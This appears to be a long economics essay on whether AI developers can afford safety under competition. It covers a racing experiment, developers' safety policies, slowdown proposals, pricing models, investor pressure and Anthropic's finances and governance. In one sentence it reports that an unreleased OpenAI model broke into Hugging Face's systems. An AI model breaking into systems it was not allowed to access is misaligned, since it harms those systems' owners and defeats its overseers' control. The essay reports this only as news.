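Fernández Domingos and Han tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 338 participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time, knowing each other's earlier choices. Safe moved a player forward by one step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points in each round. Against a Safe rival, Unsafe earned 2.4 points and Safe earned 1. Against an Unsafe rival, Unsafe earned 2 and Safe earned 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, and averaged nine rounds. The player in front at the end won 100 points, which tied players shared.

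Players who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in a third of the rounds under the 90% cap had a 30% chance of a setback.

The researchers had predicted in advance that people would play more safely under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe about equally often under the two caps. (The researchers added the 10% cap later.)

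Perhaps the cap mattered so little because players needed only a tiny lead to win. In a nine-round race against an opponent who always plays Safe, one Unsafe choice is enough to win the whole 100-point prize. Even under the 90% cap, that choice carries only a 10% chance of a setback. The player can expect about 99 points, compared with 59 for always playing Safe and sharing the prize.

Players responded more clearly to each other. When players were level and had just chosen Safe, their odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if their rival had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered that player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26%.

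This second result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant (p = 0.113) when the analysis left out what players did in the first round. The estimate also changes sign for players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival. For them, each step ahead raised the odds of choosing Unsafe again by about 19%.

Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed, and they warn that the patterns are associations and may not be causal. Every participant had a rival, so we can't learn from the experiment how people would have behaved without one. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, while much of the harm from an AI disaster would fall on others. The experiment is reasonable evidence that people match an unsafe rival, but only weak evidence that falling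 behind makes them reckless.

### What developers have written down

OpenAI's policy for managing severe risks from its models, the *Preparedness Framework*, allows for something similar. When OpenAI updated the framework in April 2025, it announced that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause.

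Such a clause could also deter rivals. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threat to race forever if the other firm speeds up can keep both firms slow. But OpenAI's conditions make its threat mild, so it may not deter rivals. The clause may not last, either. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

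Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy more fundamentally in February 2026. Under the previous version, Anthropic would restrict deployment and further scaling if it could not show that the required safeguards were in place. The new version separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause, and quoted an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead."

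Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet.

The policy still includes some promises that depend on competitors. These promises apply to models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their safety and will delay its work if necessary.

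These promises fit the models well. Armstrong and co-authors concluded that a developer far ahead of its rivals has room to be careful, and a firm may be willing to slow down if its rivals do. But neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, which is the most dangerous case in several of the models. That case also seems likely, since first place in the AI rankings changed hands within weeks in late 2026. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but does not promise to.

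Anthropic might have had to rewrite its policy even without competitors, so the revision doesn't clearly show that competition punishes safety. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it had been able to put its existing safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost, but it worried that no company may be able to provide some future safeguards alone. It cited RAND's finding that the highest standard of security against theft by foreign governments is "currently not possible." Its tests for dangerous abilities had also given ambiguous results, and governments had been slow to act.

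Still, Anthropic changed its policy in anticipation, before competition had tested it. The company had not yet reached the levels of capability at which keeping the old promise would have become expensive.

### Proposals to slow down together

The heads of leading developers have said they would slow down if others did. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he replied, as Fudenberg and Koh report in *Racing to Ruin*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

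In June, Anthropic called for a way to slow or pause development that others could verify. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, it thought a meaningful slowdown would need several well-funded labs in several countries to agree. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, Fortune (2026) reported. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were among them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said developers might have to pace their work so that society could prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

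We would expect these statements from firms that want to slow down together but not alone. A firm that didn't want to slow down could make them too, because a promise that depends on every competitor doesn't bind it until they all agree. Firms can also have selfish reasons to want common rules. Bueno de Mesquita points out that such rules reduce the pressure on a firm to sacrifice safety, and Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who worry that government intervention would mainly protect the profits of established companies.

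Anthropic takes the same position in its prospectus. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it whatever other developers do, but that the rest of its pacing plan must apply to the whole industry. Evaluators don't slow anybody down by themselves, but they could make slowing down easier if they report on models that a developer has built but not released, because hidden models make cooperation fragile in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

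On September 29, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan notes that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In Gan's model, forcing every developer to raise the share of computing power it uses for safety from 5% to 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%, but the developers also put more into research, which cancels part of the benefit.

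On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A developer that gamed it could appear to slow down while continuing to race, so its rivals would have little reason to hold back.

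## When do market power and distinct products pay for safety?

A developer can pass some of its safety costs on to customers if most of them stay when it raises its price. Suppose two companies sell chatbot subscriptions to a million people, each of whom buys one or the other. Serving a customer costs $5 a month, and the more careful company spends another 50 cents per customer on safety.

If the two chatbots are identical, everybody buys the cheaper one. The rival can charge $5.49 and take all million customers, because the careful company would lose money at that price. A five-cent difference in cost would have the same result. If their costs were equal, the companies would undercut each other until the price reached $5 and neither made a profit.

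Real chatbots differ, and people who like one company's style or have built their work around its product will pay somewhat more for it. Economists often describe such markets with logit demand, in which the odds that a customer picks the careful company are

*odds = exp(−α · (careful company's price − rival's price))*

Here *α* measures how sensitive customers are to price. If *α* is 0.2 per dollar, a company that charges $1 more than its rival still gets 45% of the customers. When each company sets its most profitable price, its markup over cost is

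*markup = 1 / (α · (1 − s))*

where *s* is its share of the customers. Two equal companies have a markup of $10 each, so they charge $15 and earn $5 million a month.

If one of them now spends 50 cents per customer on safety, it raises its price to $15.34, and its rival takes the opportunity to charge $15.17. The careful company's share falls from 50% to about 49% and its profit falls by about 3%, to $4.84 million. Its rival's profit rises by about as much. The effect of the same 50 cents is much larger where customers care more about price:

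| Price sensitivity (*α*) | Markup before the safety cost | Careful company's share | Change in its profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $10 | 49% | −3% |
| 2 | $1 | 42% | −28% |
| 20 | 10 cents | 11% | −88% |

Even in the top row, the careful company's $4.84 million isn't all rent, because both companies also have to train their next models. If training costs each of them $4.9 million a month, two equal companies would each have $100,000 left over, but the careful one would lose $60,000. AI developers have very high training costs, so they may have little to spare even with a large markup on each sale.

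### Affording safety and choosing it

A company that earns rent can afford safety work but may not choose to do it. The careful chatbot company would earn about $160,000 a month more if it stopped its safety work. It could also spend its profit on dividends or a bigger training run. Like Becker's employers, it keeps up the costly practice only as long as its owners want to.

Even a monopolist, which has the most freedom to be careful, can be reckless. *AI Safety and Competition*, a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics by Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), starts with this case. Suppose a safe product would earn a monopolist $100 million and be worth another $100 million to its customers, while an unsafe one would cost it $100 million in liability and do $1 billion of damage in all. If the monopolist has to decide at once, it will release the product whenever the chance that it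 is unsafe is below 50%. But release benefits society as a whole only if that chance is below about 17%. The monopolist would apply the 17% threshold itself if its liability were $500 million, but no amount of market power would have the same effect.

### Is the AI market slow and comfortable?

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that anyone who thinks a small safety cost must be fatal is assuming an efficient market. Millidge expected the market for advanced AI to be very inefficient because a few fairly conservative technology giants would dominate it. Millidge thought the race between Google and Microsoft's partner OpenAI would probably settle down, as such races often had in other industries, and leave a few companies with little reason to hurry. The market already seemed to have a lot of slack, since OpenAI had almost certainly held GPT-4 for months before it appeared in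 Microsoft's search engine, and Google had many unreleased models.

Millidge was right that a few companies would lead, but they had not slowed down by late 2026, when they were still losing first place to one another within weeks.

The evidence on prices is more favorable to the argument. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. Weighted by use, prices changed in 0.9% of weeks for closed models, which only the developer and its chosen partners can sell, and in 10.5% of weeks for open models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI mostly kept each model at its launch price for as long as they sold it.

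Steady prices suggest that these companies compete mainly through new releases. This is still competition, since a better model at the old price is a kind of price cut. If so, developers may be able to absorb safety work that costs money much more easily than safety work that delays a release. A developer with a large markup can afford an expensive monitor, but the markup won't bring back the customers it loses by releasing a model two months late.

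### When to release a new model

The Toulouse paper is mainly about when to release a product. Each of two companies can release its product now or spend a period testing it. A safe product earns $100 million per period, which the companies share if both sell it, and an unsafe one costs $100 million. Suppose a product has a 55% chance of being unsafe, so releasing it now loses $10 million on average. Suppose also that one period of testing would reveal any danger. The two companies would then earn the most in total by waiting.

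However, a company that releases alone and turns out to have a safe product keeps more than half of the market later. Suppose it keeps 80%, and the two products are so similar that either both are safe or both are unsafe. Going first then gives a company a 45% chance of an extra 30% of $100 million, which is worth $13.5 million. That is more than the $10 million loss, so each company releases early whatever it expects the other to do.

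If the first company would keep only 65%, going first is worth about $6.8 million. Neither company would do it alone, but each would if it expected the other to, because they would split the initial loss. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom driven by the fear of missing out. If the first company would keep only 55%, both would wait.

Competition can also make companies too slow to release products. When tests are poor and products are similar, a company may prefer to let its rival release first and learn from what happens. Choi and colleagues show that fewer companies may then release early than would maximize their joint profit. But they assume that a company can withdraw an unsafe product before it does more harm, which may not be true of an open-weight model or one that somebody has already used to help make a weapon.

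The main model leaves out price competition and product differences, but it helps show why the source of market power matters. If customers like a developer's style, many will still want its product when it arrives a month late. If they stay because leaving is difficult, the developer can also charge them more, but it has to sign them up before its rivals do. Choi and colleagues list switching costs among the causes of first-mover advantage. Lock-in could therefore pay for safety while giving the developer more reason to skip the last month of tests.

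### Safety as a way to win customers

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reports a more hopeful result about companies that build products on AI models. In the paper, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers' questions. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about canceling a booking, the agency pays for the mistake or loses some of its reputation. The provider can make the model safer for everyone, and each agency can train it further on its own data.

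An agency whose chatbot makes fewer mistakes has lower costs and takes business from the others. Because part of its gain comes at the others' expense, the agencies together would earn more if each did less safety training. Suppose five agencies offer moderately similar services and doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents. Under Tsoy's formulas, each agency then does about 53% more safety training than would maximize the industry's profit.

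The excess disappears if the agencies' services are so distinct that no customer would switch. This is the reverse of the chatbot example, where distinct products protected the careful company. The two cases differ in who pays for an accident. Price-sensitive customers favor careful sellers when unsafe products cost their sellers money, but favor careless ones when spending on safety brings sellers no reward.

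Even in Tsoy's model, more competition can reduce safety because it also leaves each firm with fewer sales. With five agencies, each would do about 17% less safety training than if there were only two.

The provider may invest too little by either standard. Its safety work helps every agency, but the provider gets back only what it can bargain for in access fees. If it expects to get half of the benefit, it will turn down a project that costs $6 million and saves the agencies $10 million. The agencies would be willing to pay for that project together, but each bargains separately.

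Frontier developers are in the provider's position when they sell to other businesses. Tsoy considers only everyday errors, and a customer would have even less reason to pay for protection against catastrophic risks. The model is good evidence that competition can improve the kinds of safety buyers notice, but it provides little evidence about costly safety.

### Do buyers leave for cheaper models?

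A developer's rent depends on how many customers would switch to a cheaper model, and in 2025 few did. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found that closed models processed 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter and earned over 95% of the revenue, although they cost about six times as much as open ones. Open models typically caught up with the best closed models on tests within three to six months, but many buyers kept paying for closed models that cost more and scored worse. If they had all switched to better open models, the average price would have fallen by more than 70%.

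Nagle and Yue can't tell whether these buyers found it hard to switch, trusted familiar companies, avoided foreign models or hadn't looked at alternatives. The reason affects how long the rent lasts, because buyers who haven't looked will eventually do so, while those who trust a company may stay for years. Some may even choose it for its reputation for safety. The benchmarks may also miss something buyers care about. According to the newsletter Interconnects, many businesses want to use open models but find them too weak at unfamiliar tasks.

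Demirer and colleagues found that customers were slow to switch providers even when the model was the same. Many companies run copies of the same open model and sell access to it, so their products are about as close to identical as any in AI. Yet a company that raised its price by 10% lost only about 10% of its usage, far short of losing every customer. The estimate covers only short-run changes, and some of these companies offer faster service, which may keep customers loyal.

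*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student paper, measured switching between open and closed models from August 2025 to February 2026. When the price of a product rose by 10%, use of a typical rival in the same group (open or closed) rose by about 1.3%, while use of a typical product in the other group rose by less than 0.1%. Prices of individual models hardly moved, so Lisk combined models into broader products, and some of the apparent price changes come from customers moving between models within a product.

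Lisk also estimates that a 10% price increase would reduce a typical product's use by only about 7%, so its revenue would rise. A company maximizing its current profit would therefore raise its price until customers became more sensitive. Either the 7% estimate is too low, which is quite possible because it depends on an assumed total market size, or developers are charging less than they could in order to grow. One start-up's founder told WNYC's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* that Anthropic and OpenAI were subsidizing subscriptions to hook customers. If so, they are spending potential rent on growth before it appears in their profits.

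### Cheap models in 2026

Demand for cheap models rose sharply in 2026. Chinese models averaged 11% of OpenRouter's traffic in 2025 but had more than 30% in every week from February 8, and at times 46%, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*. The start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek and says it saves millions. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places on OpenRouter by July. A month later, Fortune (2026) put the price of DeepSeek's V4-Pro at about a twelfth of GPT-5.5's, with comparable test scores.

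These figures overstate the threat to frontier developers because they measure tokens rather than revenue. If cheap models processed 60% of all tokens at a sixth of the price, expensive models would still bring in 80% of the revenue. OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. Nagle and Yue estimate that it handles just under 1% of all use, and its customers include many young companies that can switch easily.

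Losing customers would still cut profits. Suppose that cheap models took 60% of the subscribers in the chatbot example and the two original companies split the rest. By the logit formula, their markup would fall only from $10 to $6.25, but each company's profit would fall by three quarters, while its training costs would stay the same. This doesn't seem to have happened at the frontier yet. Anthropic's revenue was still growing fast in the third quarter of 2026 while Chinese models were leading on OpenRouter, so those models were probably doing a lot of work that nobody would have bought at Anthropic's prices.

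Amazon's Ergo, an open-weight model released on December 1, 2026, shows how close cheap models have come to more expensive ones. It passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026).

Whether Ergo is the better buy depends on how much a mistake costs to fix. If an attempt costs $10 with Opus 5.5 and $1 with Ergo, Ergo saves $9 but fails 20 percentage points more often. It stops being cheaper once a failure costs more than about $45 to fix, which is less than the cost of an hour of many programmers' time. The start-up founder who spoke to WNYC saw no point in saving a few dollars on a cheaper model if it meant spending two or three more weeks fixing its mistakes. But a company that can check answers automatically and try again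 would save a lot with Ergo.

### Older capabilities and the frontier

Cheap models push prices down most for tasks that AI could already do last year. In Amazon's (2026) coding test, Ergo beat the previous generation of closed models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 55% and 41%. But it passed only 21% of a set of difficult scientific tasks, compared with 61% for Opus 5.5 and 68% for GPT-6 Astra. A developer that still sold Opus 4.8 at its launch price would struggle to find buyers, while one that sells the best scientific model faces little competition from Ergo.

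Data over a longer period show a similar pattern. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of matching GPT-4, the best model of early 2023, fell about a thousandfold in two years. Over the same period, developers launched new models at about the same prices as the old ones. When Anthropic released a new Claude Sonnet, it mostly drew users from the previous Sonnet, not from competitors. Economists at a workshop described in MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* thought this was generally true of new models.

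A frontier developer can therefore earn rent on each new model for a while, but it has to keep replacing its models. It is uncertain how long the rent lasts. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Axios reported rivaled Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on key tests. This suggests that rent from a lead in general ability may last only a few months, though it doesn't prove Amodei wrong, because general tests don't measure cyber capabilities. Some followers also catch up by distillation, which a leader may be able to restrict.

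Pressure from open-weight models could ease if their developers stop releasing them. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) uses data from the model-sharing site Hugging Face to estimate that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its cost to a developer over the same period. Developers must therefore expect openness to pay off later, and some may lose patience. But they can't take back the models they have already released, so older capabilities would stay cheap even if every developer closed its next model.

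Frontier developers face more serious pressure from each other. In November, Artificial Analysis found that Gemini 4 Neon did about as well as Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 as a coding agent, at about half the cost per task. Suppose the careful chatbot company's rival halved its price from $15 to $7.50. The careful company would do best to charge about $12.40, but its monthly profit would still fall from $4.84 million to $1.88 million. Dropping its safety work would recover only about $140,000 of the lost profit.

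## How long will investors fund a developer that spends on safety?

After its rival halves its price, the careful chatbot company still earns $1.88 million a month on its sales. If training its next models costs $4.9 million a month, it loses about $3 million a month. An investor who puts in $36 million a year can cover that loss, and market selection won't force the company out while the money lasts.

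Investors pay less for shares in a developer if its safety spending lowers the profits they expect. Suppose they expect the careful developer to end up with a profit margin of 25% and its rival with 30%, so they value the first at $100 billion and the second at $120 billion. To raise $12 billion, the careful developer has to sell 10.7% of itself and the rival 9.1%. Both can then buy the same computing power and grow equally fast, so the cost of safety falls on the careful developer's owners. After five rounds on these terms, its original owners hold 57% of it, while the rival's hold 62%.

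Richard Cyert and James March (1963), in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm*, described a company as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and customers. They called whatever the company has left after giving each group enough to make it stay "slack". Companies build up slack in good years, mostly without meaning to, and use it up in bad ones. Slack also pays for projects that nobody could justify on a tight budget, such as costly safety work. A safety budget that comes out of slack is fairly secure while results are good, but it is easy to cut when they turn bad, unless some members of the coalition, such as employees, would leave over the cut.

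Cutting safety spending does little to keep a developer in business, though. A developer that spends $200 million a year, earns $100 million and has $100 million in the bank can last a year. If its safety work costs $5 million a year, cutting all of it would let the developer last another 19 days. Managers have a stronger reason to cut safety spending if they think doing so will persuade investors to provide more money.

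### Investors select too

Friedman accepted that a wasteful firm could survive if somebody kept adding resources from outside, but that person has to keep choosing to do so. In *Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation* (2013), Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf compared start-ups that first raised venture capital when money was plentiful with those that did so in leaner times. The first group was less likely to go public, but those that did were worth more on their first day of trading and had more patents. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf concluded that investors take more risks on unusual companies when money is plentiful.

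Start-ups usually need several rounds of funding, so an early investor's stake may be worth little if nobody pays for the next round. A careful developer could therefore lose its funding because each investor expects the others to stop, even if none of them has changed their mind about safety. Investors' views of AI can also differ on the same day. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reports that Anthropic had a successful first day of trading on November 19, the same day American stock indexes fell to seven-month lows on worries about AI.

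Investors can pressure developers into putting off safety work even when they know the delay inflates profits. Jeremy Stein (1989) explained how in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*. Suppose every developer can add $1 billion to this year's profit by putting off safety work that investors can't see. Investors know this, so when a developer reports $5 billion, they assume it really earned $4 billion. A developer that does the work reports $4 billion, and investors assume it earned $3 billion. If they value companies at 20 times profit, doing the work takes $20 billion off the developer's market value, so every developer puts it off.

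A developer falls into the trap only if its managers care about today's share price and investors can't see its safety work. It could partly escape by publishing audited figures for its safety spending.

*Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist, 2015) reports a pattern that fits Stein's model. American companies listed on the stock market invested substantially less than similar private ones and responded less to new opportunities. The difference was largest in industries where share prices react most to news about profits. However, the private companies in the study mostly had a few owners who were close to the business, so an AI developer that has raised billions from outside investors may face much of the same pressure as a listed company even before it lists.

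### What happens to workplace safety when money is tight

Studies of workplace injuries give more direct evidence about safety. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched injury records from American workplaces with their parent companies' accounts for 2002 to 2009. When a company's ratio of debt to assets rose by one standard deviation, its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries the next year, and 6.5% more injuries serious enough to make someone miss a day of work.

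Badly run companies might have both more debt and more accidents, so Cohn and Wardlaw also looked at three events that changed cash flow much more at some companies than at others: a 2004 tax holiday on profits brought home from abroad, the start of the financial crisis, and large swings in the price of oil. They estimate that a one-standard-deviation rise in cash flow cuts injuries by 8.4% to 11.9%. The effect was larger at companies with more debt.

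One weakness in the evidence is that, outside these three events, the link between cash flow and injuries disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time. But different companies gained or lost in each event, so some hidden difference between companies is unlikely to have produced the same result every time.

Cohn and Wardlaw think that safety is easy to cut because its benefits arrive slowly and serious accidents are rare. This applies even more to protection against an AI catastrophe. They found that a company's value was 6.1% lower for each standard deviation increase in its injury rate, so some of these companies were probably cutting safety work that would have paid for itself. An AI developer that is short of cash has even less financial reason to keep safety work that will never pay for itself.

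Lenders can add to the pressure. Many loans include covenants, which are promises about the borrower's finances. If the borrower breaks one, the lender gains more power. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that safety for rank-and-file employees got worse after companies broke covenants and lenders stepped in.

Pressure from shareholders seems to have a similar effect, even at companies with plenty of cash. Analysts forecast listed companies' profits, and share prices tend to drop sharply when a company misses the forecast. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) found more injuries at companies that met or just beat the forecast than at those that missed it or beat it comfortably. The sample covered 868 companies from 2002 to 2011, according to *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (MEC&F Expert Engineers,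 2017), which reprints the researchers' summary. *Managers may compromise safety due to earnings expectations, study says* (Magelssen, 2017) puts the difference at about 12%.

Injuries were lower both at the companies that did worse and at those that did better, so poor performance alone can't easily explain this. At the companies in the middle, more injuries were associated with heavier workloads and with cuts in spending that managers could easily postpone. The pattern was weaker where unions were strong, where the government was a large customer, and where injuries raised a company's insurance premiums more. So managers seem to cut less when someone notices the cuts or the company has to pay for them.

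More money doesn't always make work safer. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) found that injuries in American metal mines rose when metal prices rose. Safety work takes time away from digging, which is worth more when prices are high. Changes that gave mines more cash without making their output more valuable reduced injuries.

Computing power creates the same conflict, because a chip running a safety test can't serve a customer. In *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Rijo (2026) reports that Anthropic rented $5.0 billion of computing power on short-term contracts in the third quarter, at much higher prices than in its multi-year contracts. A developer in that position may be tempted to take chips from safety work even if it has plenty of cash.

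### Three kinds of backer

Google DeepMind gets its money from its parent company, so it doesn't have to hold funding rounds or defend a share price of its own, and its safety work needs the support of only one investor. But it can't turn to another investor if Google's managers lose patience, and its budget can suffer from problems unrelated to AI. Owen Lamont's *Cash Flow and Investment* (1997) shows this happening at oil companies, which also cut investment in their non-oil businesses when oil prices collapsed in 1986.

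Other developers raise money from companies that sell them computing power. Suppose a chipmaker keeps half of its sales as profit. If it invests $10 billion in a developer that spends it all on the chipmaker's products, the chipmaker gets $5 billion back before its shares in the developer have earned anything. It can therefore tolerate low profits from the developer, and it might welcome a safety monitor that needs more chips. It would find a developer that stops training new models much less attractive.

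Anthropic's funding contracts show these priorities. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets. Broadcom, a chip supplier, agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes, a form of debt, instead of rent. Anthropic can't draw this money as cash, so it can't spend it on safety researchers. Interest compounds quarterly at 9%, or at 13% if Anthropic issues the notes while in breach of the agreement. If Anthropic used the full $42 billion at once and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $66 billion at 9% or $80 billion at 13%.

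Public shareholders who dislike a company's safety spending can't take their money back from the company. They can only sell their shares to someone else, which may lower the price but doesn't reduce the company's cash. A low price does mean the company must sell more shares to raise the same amount later, and it immediately reduces the value of employees' shares. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* warned in June 2026 that if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot first, analysts might judge Anthropic "slow and too safe." A developer can ignore such judgments for longer if it sold a lot of shares while the price was high.

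### Anthropic's cash and commitments

Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash when it filed its prospectus in October. Among companies that aren't banks, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway had more at the end of June (Williams 2026, *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*). The November listing raised $93.5 billion, of which Anthropic received $91.6 billion before fees (Anthropic 2026). Early reports gave a total of about $81 billion because they left out extra shares that the underwriters had an option to buy. Seven suppliers and their affiliates, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26.0 billion of non-voting shares at the same price. If Anthropic's cash had changed little since the filing, these sales would have brought it to about $249 billion.

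It has promised to spend far more than that. By November it had signed purchase and lease commitments worth $900.9 billion, mostly for computing power, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). $70.7 billion of this is due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

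Anthropic's customers have made much smaller promises in return. Kahn (2026) explains in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic owes much of this money whether or not it uses the capacity, while many customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had committed to buy about $10.8 billion of undelivered services, or 15% of Anthropic's bill for the year starting that October.

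The share sales created slack, but the contracts use it up. By Cyert and March's definition, much of the $249 billion may not be slack, since Anthropic needs it to keep its suppliers. The contracts also resemble debt, which was associated with more injuries in Cohn and Wardlaw's study. Anthropic has warned that failing to meet some obligations could put it in default on other agreements too (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company plans for this risk by assuming growth near the 10th percentile of its forecast, a level it thinks it has about a 90% chance of exceeding.

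### A year without new funding

If Anthropic could raise no more money after November and its revenue stayed at the third-quarter pace of about $68 billion a year, it would fall about $16 billion short in the first year, or 6% of its cash. That year it would owe $70.7 billion on its contracts and spend about $13 billion on staff, sales and marketing, at the rate Franzen gives for the first half of 2026.

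The other $381 billion is due by the end of 2030, which raises the bills to about $117 billion a year. The shortfall would then grow to about $62 billion a year.

| Yearly revenue | Shortfall in the first year | Cash runs out | Cash would have run out without the November sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| $68 billion | $16 billion | After 2030 | Summer 2029 |
| $34 billion | $49 billion | Autumn 2029 | Summer 2028 |

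These rough estimates leave out interest, taxes and any new contracts, and assume the later bills are spread evenly. Broadcom's notes would also let Anthropic put off some of the rent.

A year without new funding would therefore force few changes at Anthropic. It could even afford a long delay for safety. If it held back new models for six months and lost a third of its revenue in that time, the loss would be about $11 billion, less than 5% of its cash. The larger danger is that the customers it lost would not return, because its bills would keep growing without their revenue.

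Several years without new funding or growth would force Anthropic to renegotiate contracts, rent out spare capacity or train fewer models. Dropping safety work would hardly help, because if that work costs 5% of revenue, ending it would save $3.4 billion a year against a shortfall of $62 billion. Some safety work might become cheaper, since it could use idle chips that Anthropic had to pay for anyway. But Anthropic would be more tempted to shorten tests, because a finished model earns nothing until it is approved, and the company would owe nearly $10 billion every month.

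### Who decides how Anthropic uses its slack

For the next few years, whether Anthropic keeps up its safety work depends more on who controls the company than on whether it can pay. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two further barriers to shareholder pressure. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company, can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. The seven founders control one share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

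An investor who wanted to stop the safety work could buy every Anthropic share on the stock market and still not control the company. This blocks the kind of takeover that threatened the careful developer in the opening example. But it protects whatever the company's leaders want to do, including cutting safety work. Anthropic can also opt out of some of Nasdaq's rules on independent directors because the trust elects most of the board (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*).

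The barriers don't stop investors from applying pressure through contracts. Google's non-voting shares give it almost no say over the board, but a revenue target attached to $30 billion may influence managers more than a vote would. If Anthropic were close to missing such a target, delaying a popular model for a safety test would become very expensive.

Critics also doubt that the trust can restrain Anthropic's own leaders. Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who follows AI companies' safety promises, argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024) that a large majority of shareholders might be able to overrule the trust, and complained that Anthropic had not published the terms. Anthropic has since published the trust agreement with its prospectus, but Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can still overrule the trust, and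 that the trust will run the company only once enough founders have left. He thinks it looks like a good body for corporate governance but not for AI safety.

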